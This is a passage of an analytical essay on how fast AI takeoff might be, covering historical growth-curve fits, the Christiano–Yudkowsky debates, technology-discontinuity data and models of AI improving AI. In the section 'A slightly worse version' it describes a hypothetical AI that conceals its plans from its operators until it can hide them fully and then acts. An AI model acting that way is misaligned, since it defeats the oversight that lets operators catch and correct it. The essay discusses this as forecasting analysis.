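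Their formula was *N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99, where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. It corresponds to an *e* of about 1.01 and typically differed from the 24 estimates by 7%. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The fit had a margin of 5.5 years either way, so it could not justify choosing a particular day. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), the day was von Foerster's birthday.

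The formula failed long before the date passed. The table compares its values for the start of each listed year with world population. Johansen and Sornette give the years in which population reached successive billions, and the recent figure is a United Nations estimate.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
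| 2025 | 96 | about 8.2 |

For almost three decades after publication, the real population was larger than the curve predicted. Willms finds in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still larger in 1994, halfway to the date, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it began to fall behind around 1993. The real and predicted populations were so close in those years that different population estimates could easily explain the disagreement.

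The formula stopped fitting because birth rates fell. At a population of 4 billion, it implies growth of about 2.1% a year, close to the highest rate ever recorded, in the 1960s. At 8.2 billion, it implies 4.4%, but the actual growth rate has fallen by about half since its peak. Women had four children on average in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 today, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, which also reports a UN projection that population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. It has since fallen by roughly that much, without the central control mechanism that they jokingly called a "peoplo-stat".

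The curve would have failed even if birth rates had stayed high. At the start of 2025 it required the population to grow by 53% a year. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of humanity, so each of them would have had to bear about two children a year, even if nobody died.

### A singularity in 2052

The physicists Johansen and Sornette returned to the question with more data: world population and output from year 0 to the late 1990s, and stock market indices that included a version of the Dow Jones extended back to 1790. They found that all of these had grown faster than exponentially. Their preferred date for the singularity was 2052, give or take ten years.

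A model by the economist Michael Kremer offers a reason why population and output might share a date. For most of history, better technology increased population rather than output per person, which stayed near subsistence. More people meant more inventors, who improved technology further. If technology's growth rate is proportional to population, and population follows technology, then population's growth rate is also proportional to its size, which is the case *e* = 1. Output could grow faster still once there was a surplus above subsistence. In *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), the surplus per person rises with population, so world output up to 1973 grows roughly as the square of population.

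The date of 2052 is less certain than its margin suggests. A plain hyperbolic curve gave 2078 for population and 2068 for the Dow. Johansen and Sornette got earlier dates by adding waves that become more frequent as the singularity approaches. This gave two solutions for the population data, 2056 and 2079, and they chose 2056 because it fitted better. They estimated the margin by refitting the curve with a few data points added or dropped, but left out the one version, ending in 1970, that disagreed with the rest. A curve with this many adjustable parameters can fit a short, noisy series closely without describing the process that produced it.

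Their curve put the Dow at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026, although they advised taking the extrapolation with a "hand-full of salt". The index first closed above 40,000 in May 2024, more than three years after the end of 2020.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970, but argued that friction and the finite size of the system always round off real singularities. In theory, for example, a coin spinning on a table wobbles faster and faster through infinitely many turns as it settles, but in practice friction stops it. They thought the slowdown showed that humanity had already entered the transition to a new regime, which might be a long recession, a balance with nature, or renewed growth through the settlement of other planets.

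This reply makes the theory hard to test, since both faster and slower growth would count in its favour. It is still relevant to how sudden the change would be, because the slowdown began about 80 years before the predicted date. That looks abrupt on the scale of the two thousand years studied, of which it is only 4%, but it is about as long as a human lifetime.

### Roodman's model of world output

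David Roodman, working for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, studied the value of the world's annual output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His series starts at $1.6 billion, which is four million people at a subsistence income of $400 each, and ends at $73.6 trillion. He added random shocks to the hyperbolic curve, partly hoping to make infinity possible rather than inevitable.

In Roodman's fitted model, output starting from its 2019 level reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that it never reaches infinity is 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability assumes the model is right, and Roodman's own tests show where it is wrong. For each year tested, he fitted the model only to earlier data and checked where actual output fell among the simulated histories. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so growth in the nineteenth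 century was faster than the model predicted. In all four tests since 1990, output was low compared with the simulations. If the model were correct, the percentiles would be scattered evenly, without such runs of high or low results.

Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, even though world output accelerated over the preceding ten thousand. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the recent steadiness to the demographic transition. For most of those ten thousand years, extra output supported extra people, who produced extra ideas. Once richer families began to have fewer children, extra output no longer led to a larger population. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that new ideas probably become harder to find, in which case the population must grow just to keep economic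 growth steady. The same change in family size that made von Foerster's forecast fail therefore weakens Roodman's, unless something else takes over population's role. Roodman considers AI the most plausible candidate.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* raises a different objection, that forecasts of explosion depend on a small difference in an exponent. In the models it criticises, output depends on machines and other inputs that people can accumulate. If the exponent on those inputs is slightly below 1, diminishing returns set in and growth settles down, while an exponent slightly above 1 sends output to infinity. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to steady exponential growth, which requires an exponent of exactly 1. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026) similarly argues that theory explains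 accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. He still presents his model as an outside view, based only on the long record, to weigh against the reasonable expectation that world growth will fall to 2.5% a year or less.

Roodman does not expect output to become infinite. In one simulation he let the economy use up natural resources faster than they recovered, and explosive growth turned into collapse. He takes the infinities in his model as a sign that the human economy is unstable and might spike or plunge. This conclusion is weaker than a prediction that growth will reach infinity on a certain date, but the evidence supports it better.

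### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fits a similar record, two million years of world output, with three exponential modes instead of one accelerating curve. The modes are hunting, farming and industry, and none of them reaches infinity on any date. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before.

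In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), Hanson put the current doubling time of output at 15 years. A growth mode a hundred times faster would double output about every eight weeks. Growing a few hundredfold takes about eight doublings, or 120 years at the current pace, and he estimated that the industrial mode had already lasted about a century. He therefore thought a new mode might arrive within the next 50 years or so, with a doubling time of between one month and four years. In a later paper, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

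The pattern is weak evidence because it contains only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. The data also do not clearly favour steps over a continuous curve. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* notes that either continuous acceleration or a new growth mode could explain why growth was so much faster in the industrial era. Johansen and Sornette report that Hanson himself plotted the same series against the time left until 2050 and got a reasonably straight line, which is how a hyperbolic curve looks on such a graph, with ripples at the transitions.

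### Kurzweil's law and the year 2045

Kurzweil argues that technological progress grows exponentially and that the rate of exponential growth itself rises. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) concludes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure follows if the rate doubles every decade and each decade counts at its final rate: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

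Neither version of the law produces a singular point. The faster version, a double exponential, arises when *x* grows at a rate proportional to *x*·log *x* instead of *x*^(1+*e*). The logarithm of *x* then grows exponentially, so *x* is finite on every date. Kurzweil knew that power-law growth reaches infinity in finite time, but he preferred the double exponential because it matched the trends and because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge with finite matter and energy.

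The date therefore depends on a chosen threshold. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his criterion that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings. If capacity doubled every year, a millionfold threshold would bring the date forward by ten years, and a trillionfold one would push it back by ten. The curve provides no basis for choosing one threshold over another. It also has no natural bend, since the place where an exponential curve appears to shoot upwards moves with the scale of the graph.

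Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, argues that Kurzweil's numbers become absurd if taken literally. Kurzweil had written that the achievements of the twentieth century amounted to twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that the world would repeat them in fourteen years and then again in seven. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and the world would repeat the twentieth century's progress infinitely many times before 2028. But a rate of progress that doubles every decade gives intervals of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, which shrink more and more slowly and have no finite total. Bess's objection therefore applies only if the intervals keep halving, which exponential growth does not imply.

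### Milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil also supports his law with charts of milestones, from the origin of life to the computer, in which the gaps between events shrink towards the present. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled one of the lists Kurzweil used, objected to both the milestones and the curve.

Choosing milestones and deciding that they are equally important is a matter of judgement, and people remember recent events in more detail. Suppose a historian lists as many events from the past 10 years as from the 90 before them and the 900 before those. The gaps between events will shrink towards the year of writing, so a list made in 1900 would show history accelerating towards 1900. Johansen and Sornette cite a list of economic crises in Western history that converges on 2080, give or take 30 years. The list contains two dates for ancient Egypt, more than two thousand years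 apart, and four for Great Britain between 1775 and 1935.

Kurzweil answered this kind of objection by combining fifteen lists from different compilers, which showed the same trend. Their agreement makes it unlikely that one person's taste produced the trend, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the compilers share, and they probably all favor recent events.

Modis objected that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. Bacteria in a dish multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology, but argues that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so a chain of S-curves adds up to continued exponential growth. The history of computing so far supports him. But the chain continues only if each successor arrives on time and has a higher ceiling than the last, and a past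 trend cannot guarantee either. The whole chain might also be the lower part of a larger S-curve. When an S-curve is a tenth of the way to its ceiling, its growth rate is only 10% below its starting rate, a difference that noisy data can easily hide.

### How sudden would growth be on these curves?

Most of the fitted curves that become infinite on a date describe a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, under which a takeoff is slow if output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes the share 1 − 2^(−*e*) of the time left, where *e* is a constant that varies between curves, so the takeoff is slow whenever *e* is below 2. Von Foerster's population curve has an *e* of about 1, and Roodman's projections for world output imply about 0.56. If Roodman's curve became infinite at the start of 2047, the four-year doubling would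 run from 2034 to 2038, and the first one-year doubling would begin late in 2043.

The last hundred hours before the date would still contain infinitely many doublings. A hard takeoff in Vinge's sense would therefore come at the end of the curve, where delays and shortages make the formula unreliable. The fits are informative about the years before the date, but they cannot show what would happen in the final days.

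Hanson's growth modes allow a more abrupt change. If the doubling time fell from 15 years to eight weeks within a few months, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test. Hanson's fit gives some reason to expect a gentler change, since industry complemented farming, which made the industrial revolution smoother than the shift from hunting to farming. We cannot tell from past output whether the next mode would complement industry or replace it.

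Kurzweil's exponential is the softest of these courses. If capacity doubled every year, it would double as usual in the year it passed a billion times its starting level, so people would need to know that threshold in advance to notice crossing it.

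## Why do some expect a sudden change and others a gradual one?

People who disagree about the speed of a takeoff argue mostly about mechanism, because curves fitted to past growth cannot show how its last stage would go. Yudkowsky expects a sudden change because he thinks a small improvement in the design of a mind can enormously increase what it can do. Hanson and Christiano expect a gradual one because, in most fields, many people improve a technology in small steps and put each version to use. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano writes that the two sides disagree mainly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AI. He thinks weaker systems will already have transformed the world by then, and admits he doesn't really understand the opposite view.

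### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question on a blog in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson thought AI would change the world much as farming and industry had. Many people would improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and later inventions would build on earlier ones, as railways did on steam engines. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built roughly human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own abilities would make it superintelligent. He thought this would take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

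Hanson's conclusion follows if capability consists of a great many separate tools and skills that different people develop and trade. No single project could then supply enough of them to leave everyone else behind. This is compatible with his suggestion that world output might one day double in weeks, because the whole economy would speed up together.

Yudkowsky denies that capability comes in so many separate pieces. He thinks one core of general ability can work across many fields, and in 2021 he argued that the language model GPT-3 had already shown more generality than Hanson's view allowed. Language models count against the idea that engineers must build each skill separately. They are weaker evidence that one project can get far ahead of the others, since several companies now train them.

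Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploads, copies of human brains that run on computers. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes that scenario look unlikely. But his argument about many contributors doesn't depend on uploads, and Christiano took up parts of it in "Takeoff speeds" (2018).

### Chimpanzees and humans

Chimpanzees and humans have very similar brains, but only humans build nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a chat log that begins with Yudkowsky's comments on "Takeoff speeds". In it, he estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" and less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. He thinks the change that separates the two species cannot have been large, because natural selection adds genes a few at a time. Selection favoured ancestors who chipped handaxes and outwitted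 one another, and the same brains later turned out to be able to do physics.

Yudkowsky concludes that a small change in a mind's design can make it more capable in many fields at once. AI researchers might come across such a change without first building systems that are almost as general and have a tenth of the impact.

Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for technology. Chimpanzees are bad at it partly because they did not evolve under pressure to be good at it, so they are a poor guide to how useful a nearly human mind would be if its makers had tried to make it useful. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so he expects the gains to come earlier and in smaller steps. Yudkowsky grants that progress should look somewhat different when people aim at generality. But he objects that Christiano has shown only that evolution and engineering differ, and has given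 no reason why progress through engineering should be smooth.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, doubts that the human brain contains a fundamentally new algorithm. In a later conversation with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he suggests that better hardware and a gradual increase in selection for thinking, communication and culture could account for the difference. Cotra asks why, if so, AI shouldn't also reach human level by steadily enlarging existing systems. Yudkowsky answers that the Wright brothers did not need a new kind of steel to build the first aeroplane that flew.

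The comparison between humans and chimpanzees shows that a modest change in design can have enormous effects. But this is a single case, and the change happened over evolutionary time, so we cannot infer from it whether engineers would need days or decades to make a similar advance.

### Unused computing power

Unlike a brain, a program can be enlarged a hundredfold overnight by running it on more chips. Yudkowsky argues that once developers have a working artificial mind, they could enlarge it this way and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times faster. The enlarged mind might then have more thinking power than people had put into designing it, and could design a substantially better one. The jump would come from a hardware overhang, meaning chips that already existed but that nobody had known how to use so well.

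The size of a jump depends on how much developers are already spending. A team that trained its first general system for $100 million could seek $10 billion to make it a hundred times larger. A team that had already spent $10 billion would need $1 trillion. Christiano therefore gives great weight to investment. He expects companies to have put trillions of dollars into AI before it becomes powerful enough to take over its own development, and by then they should have used up most of the cheap improvements. In his view, a jump like the one made by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, happens when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had done the work. Even that jump, he says, equaled only a few years of ordinary progress.

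Yudkowsky replies that the money may go to the wrong projects. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with what the world spent on travel, and he estimates that AlphaGo's team had about fifteen people. The breakthrough could come from a strange prototype outside mainstream AI research, even while trillions go into the mainstream. Heavy investment would then make the jump larger, because a better algorithm would have many more chips to run on.

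Shulman thinks this would take too much luck. He expects progress to speed up wildly as AI helps improve both hardware and software, but he thinks an algorithmic leap of almost unprecedented size at exactly the same time would be a "separate, additional miracle".

### Thresholds

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 further neutrons on average and keeps growing if each produces 1.001. Likewise, a barely noticeable change to an AI system could mean that it no longer needs its human engineers.

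Christiano argues that systems that are mediocre at improving AI will come before systems that are good at it. He expects AI to eventually double the pace of the entire research field. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, these and all later doublings would fit into a single year, so even his gradual version could end very abruptly. But people would have seen the acceleration coming. Around the time AI overtakes human researchers, he thinks its usefulness will take about a year to double, not weeks.

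Yudkowsky did not dispute that a mediocre self-improver would come before a good one, but he said it might come only a month or an hour earlier. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time by the standards of evolution. He also doubted that anyone could draw a meaningful graph of AI progress. Christiano proposed measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. In a separate conversation, "Christiano and Yudkowsky," he suggested tracking how well AI does at advancing AI without human input.

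A chain reaction can give more warning than Yudkowsky's comparison implies. If each improvement triggers 0.9 more on average, one initial improvement leads to only ten in total, but at 0.99 it leads to a hundred and at 0.999 to a thousand. Developers whose systems approached the threshold of one gradually would see them become vastly more useful for research before the process could sustain itself. But if a single upgrade raised the average from 0.5 to 1.1, they would have seen a total of only two beforehand. Crossing the threshold would therefore be a surprise only if the average rose in large steps, or so quickly that nobody had time to react.

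Christiano accepts one route to a hard takeoff. He thinks one would be very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and one day became willing.

### A slightly worse version

Christiano expects gradual change because a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build than the thing itself. If many people want the thing and the worse version is nearly as valuable, someone will build and use the worse version first. AI that could transform the economy would be worth a great deal, so many people will be trying to build it, and he concludes that somewhat weaker systems will have had a huge effect before the most powerful ones arrive. Similarly, he argues that years before an AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, another would have been able to do it in a month, and would have done it first.

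The claim that a slightly worse version would be "nearly as valuable" is the weak point. Yudkowsky asks where to find the company that had 95% of Amazon's ideas and now has 10% of its market value, or the cryptocurrency that preceded Bitcoin by a year and handled a tenth as many transactions. His examples show that a small difference in design can accompany a large difference in success. But customers tend to gather on one shopping site or one currency, so a close imitation can fail even if it works almost as well. The examples are less persuasive about tools, because a slightly worse tool can usually still do some of the work.

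His better example is an AI that wants to hide its plans. If it can conceal only 95% of what its actions mean, it has good reason to do nothing, because its operators would catch it if it acted. Once it can conceal everything, it can act. A small gain in ability would change its behaviour completely, and nobody would have seen a weaker version of the attack first.

The case for gradual change also depends on people using the weaker systems, not just building them. Yudkowsky notes that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the delay comes from approval, so designing it in an hour would change little. He thinks much of the economy works like this, and that inventions succeed there only if they are clever enough to get around the rules, as Bitcoin did for a while. Christiano thinks AI could still do a lot in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining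 equipment, and finds it improbable that every country would forbid it. This part of their disagreement is more about what governments will allow than about how AI will develop, and the answer could differ between industries.

### Jumps in past technologies

If most technologies improved in sudden leaps, Christiano's appeal to ordinary progress would fail. AI Impacts looked for such leaps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it kept extending until 2020. The researchers collected inventions that might have caused sudden progress, such as the cotton gin and the printing press. They chose measures for each, gathered historical data and estimated the earlier rate of improvement. They then measured the size of each jump by how many years earlier the new record arrived than that rate predicted.

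The researchers studied 21 areas of technology and 38 trends. They called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new value was plainly outside it.

| Size of jump | Number of jumps | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 10 years or more, robust | 20 | 16 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 100 years or more, robust | 14 | 12 |

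Ten events account for all fourteen jumps in the last row. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that each event clearly added more to some measure than another century on the old trend would have. Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per weight of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years on the old trend would have. By contrast, the rating of the best chess program shows no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition also shows no such jump in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the field's main competition by a wide margin, although the researchers had only two earlier years of data.

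Roughly a third of the trends contain a large, robust jump. The researchers treat that as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are, because they picked trends that looked likely to contain them. They also studied some trends for only a short period, so they may have missed a few jumps. The size of a jump depends on the curve they assumed. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it had been growing hyperbolically.

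Jumps also seem less common in measures that come closer to what a product is for. Among trends in single features, such as the height of a building or the length of a bridge, 13 of 16 had a jump of at least ten years. Among the measures closer to a product's purpose, only two of six did, and none of their jumps reached a century. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive force per dollar, though on weak evidence. Cotra makes the same point about the Wright brothers, whose flight set a record but did not suddenly reduce the cost of travelling a mile, which was what many people were trying to improve. This favours Christiano, who expects smooth progress where competition is strong, though the second group contains only six trends.

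Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questions whether the history of other technologies bears on AI. He asks why ships or bridges would develop differently in a universe where some algorithm for human-level scientific reasoning takes little compute than in one where no such algorithm exists. Yudkowsky compares the exercise to measuring how high various animals fly at the dawn of humanity to estimate whether a species will ever leave the atmosphere. Shulman replies that the record covers a huge number of ideas, including some in computer science, and that very few produced a massive jump without a cruder predecessor.

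Shulman's reply justifies a sceptical starting point, though evidence about AI itself could still overturn it. But the study's thresholds are too high for AI. A jump equal to ten years of progress is modest for bridges but enormous for AI, where the best systems look dated after two years. A single advance worth five years of AI progress might leave governments and competitors with no time to respond, yet AI Impacts would not have counted it.

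### The exchange of 2021

In the September 2021 chat, Christiano tried to turn these arguments into predictions. He expected AI to become useful gradually in one field after another and to pass slowly through the human range on many tasks. He thought Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing system, was still useless. He expected slightly less bad assistants to follow, and then better ones, with revenue starting below $10 million a year and doubling annually. He estimated spending on AI research and development at around $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions before the process ended.

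Yudkowsky said that such sums sounded "pretty darn prohibited" by his model, because regulation would keep AI from earning enough to justify them. His confident predictions were about the last stage, when a project would cross some threshold of generality or self-improvement and the world would end soon afterwards, possibly without any earlier system that had 90% of the technology and earned a trillion dollars. He was much less definite about the years before that. He would not have been surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere had adopted it within two. He also would not have been greatly surprised to see self-driving cars and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions by 2031.

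Such broad expectations left little to bet on. Christiano complained that someone who predicts nothing in advance should not claim afterwards that events have proved him right. Yudkowsky also could not collect on a bet on his most distinctive prediction if it came true. In the later conversation, Cotra proposed betting on how many of a set of AI performance measures would rise above their trends. Yudkowsky was interested but pessimistic. He expected trouble over what counted as a break in a trend, and he thought that he and Christiano would both start by looking up the same data, since each believed that his own theory fitted ordinary events.

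Christiano and Yudkowsky did settle on one event: an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%. If the probabilities were exactly 8% and 16%, an observer who had trusted both men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal. Without one, the observer would favour Christiano by only about a tenth, a ratio of 92 to 84. Christiano thought it reasonable to adjust by less than this, because neither of them had considered the question carefully.

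In the same post, he gave a hard takeoff, or sudden change, a 30% chance and said that an AI gold medal might move him to 50%. The 30% estimate is close to the figure of about one in three that Astral Codex Ten reported for him in 2022.

### AI progress since 2021

Yudkowsky won the bet. An AI system reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, and in July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold. Both solved the first five problems but not the sixth, which was the hardest by the rule Christiano had set. He had given AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of the four years. He had also said that a gold medal without solving it would change his mind somewhat less than solving it would.

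When he wrote his post, OpenAI had only just announced a program that could solve some olympiad problems, so reaching gold took about three and a half years. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier, a set of research-level problems, was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 it was 97.6%, on a corrected version of the set. Christiano had expected AI to pass slowly through the human range on many tasks, which did not happen here. This is weaker evidence about his central claim, which concerns fields where companies have invested heavily for years. He had noted before the contest that theorem proving was not one of them.

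Investment has gone the way Christiano predicted. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Not all of this is for AI, and spending on buildings and chips is not spending on research. Even so, the sums are much closer to the trillions he predicted than to what Yudkowsky's remarks about regulation would suggest, and the companies planned them before any machine surpassed people at everything.

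Christiano's predictions about who would profit were less accurate. He expected competitors to reduce the large mark-up that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could charge, but Fortune reported in August 2026 that the company's quarterly revenue had doubled to $96 billion. Revenue is not the same as mark-up, but Nvidia has kept its lead in a crowded and very profitable market for longer than he thought likely. His case for gradual change rests partly on competition eroding such leads.

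Both sides can cite the history of coding assistants. The assistants were weak for years, found paying users and improved, much as Christiano had said. Then Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That figure is the company's own count, and it depends on how much engineers use Claude as well as how capable Claude is. Even if an assistant improves at a steady rate, engineers may switch to it all at once when it becomes more convenient than writing the code themselves.

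The predictions on which the two men differ most sharply remain untested. World output has not doubled in four years, let alone in one, but both expected ordinary growth at this stage. No AI system has improved itself to superintelligence, so nobody knows whether a mediocre version of such a system would come years before a good one or only an hour before. Growing investment in AI doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's prototype at the edge of the field, because he allowed that a trillion dollars might go into AI research before it appeared.

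Evidence for Christiano's view could appear well before a takeoff ends. Yudkowsky said that if AI clearly caused the world economy to grow by 10% in a year, that would sound much more like Christiano's forecast than his own. They found no comparable early sign for Yudkowsky's forecast. Yudkowsky imagined that Christiano might declare him right six months before the end, but saw only a "tiny utility" in that.

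## When does AI that improves AI keep speeding up?

The time between a mediocre self-improving AI and a good one would depend partly on how much faster research goes when better AI does it, and on how much more research each further improvement takes. Researchers can try to measure both. Later improvements tend to take more research because people usually find the easy ones first.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term even where people still do almost all the work, while other writers reserve it for full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask more narrowly whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the supply of human researchers and computing power stopped growing.

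### A model with one unknown

Suppose AI does all AI research and the number of chips is fixed. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work of a given quality that those chips can do. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If each researcher is just as productive when more work in parallel, research then goes twice as fast.

The work also gets harder. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles once. For efficiency to double, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), which is about 1.41 if *r* = 2 and 4 if *r* = 0.5. Each doubling of efficiency takes that many times as much research as the one before.

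Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. Twice as many researchers do that work, so it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long.

If *r* = 1, the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty, so every doubling takes the same time and efficiency grows exponentially. If *r* = 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the whole infinite series takes about 41 months. Von Foerster's population curve reaches infinity on a particular date for the same mathematical reason, and no real process could follow such a curve to the end. If *r* = 0.7 and the first doubling again takes 12 months, the second takes about 16 months and the tenth more than 14 years. Efficiency still grows without limit, but ever more slowly, even though AI does all the research.

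### Estimates of *r*

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) looked at how much AI algorithms have improved from past research effort. They concluded that *r* could be above 1, meaning that the feedback would overcome diminishing returns without any additional chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the same quantity by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. One study they collect finds that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two thirds each year, so efficiency triples. Staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. They assume that research effort also tripled each year, which gives an *r* of about 1, the boundary value.

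The other efficiency estimates they collect would make *r* much higher or much lower. The table keeps their assumption that effort triples each year. "Pretraining" is the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | *r* | Second doubling, if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 | 39 months |
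| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 | 14 months |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 | 12 months |
| 3.5-fold | The whole development process | 1.1 | 11 months |
| 10-fold | The whole development process | 2.1 | 8 months |

If research effort only doubled each year, every *r* in the table would be about 1.6 times higher. The evidence is therefore consistent with anything from rapid slowing to rapid acceleration.

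These figures may also be too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. Companies made the past gains while the computing power they used for training grew four- to fivefold a year, and some of the new methods may work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of software efficiency and computing power. With computing power of 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further adds nothing unless computing power also grows. A researcher who had only watched the two rise together would have seen no sign of this limit.

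### How strong is the loop in 2026?

People still do a large part of AI research, so doubling software efficiency does not yet double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the shortfall. They track capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. From past models, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With *r* = 1, the loop then sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%.

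To estimate the actual gain, the economists compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in 2025 it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. A year or so later, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, well below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but expect the gain per point to be rising, because recent models help researchers far more than early ones did.

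The 15% threshold depends on *r*. With the table's highest value, 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. With 0.83, it rises to 18%. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the economists, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more confident that the loop is weak. In September 2026, he calculated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures of 9% and 15% imply that it would have to be only 1.7 times stronger. Much of the difference could come from how much one trusts reported productivity gains. Technical workers METR surveyed in 2026 estimated their own productivity gain at between 1.4-fold and twofold. That gain, spread over the same 16 points, is 2% to 4% per point. At that rate, the loop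 would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

Naam also points to OpenAI's records of how its models perform on the company's research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. They reached 80% success on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's results were no better than the average for the year so far. On METR's coding benchmark, a leading model reached 80% on three-hour tasks, but Naam concedes that the two sets of tasks differ. He adds that Anthropic reported AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of its research tasks, but completing none autonomously.

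These records are good evidence that full automation had not arrived by the summer of 2026, but it is hard to infer *r* from them, and *r* determines what would happen after full automation. An AI that needs a person's help every 15 minutes adds much less to research than one that can work alone, so the loop could become several times stronger once AI no longer needs that help.

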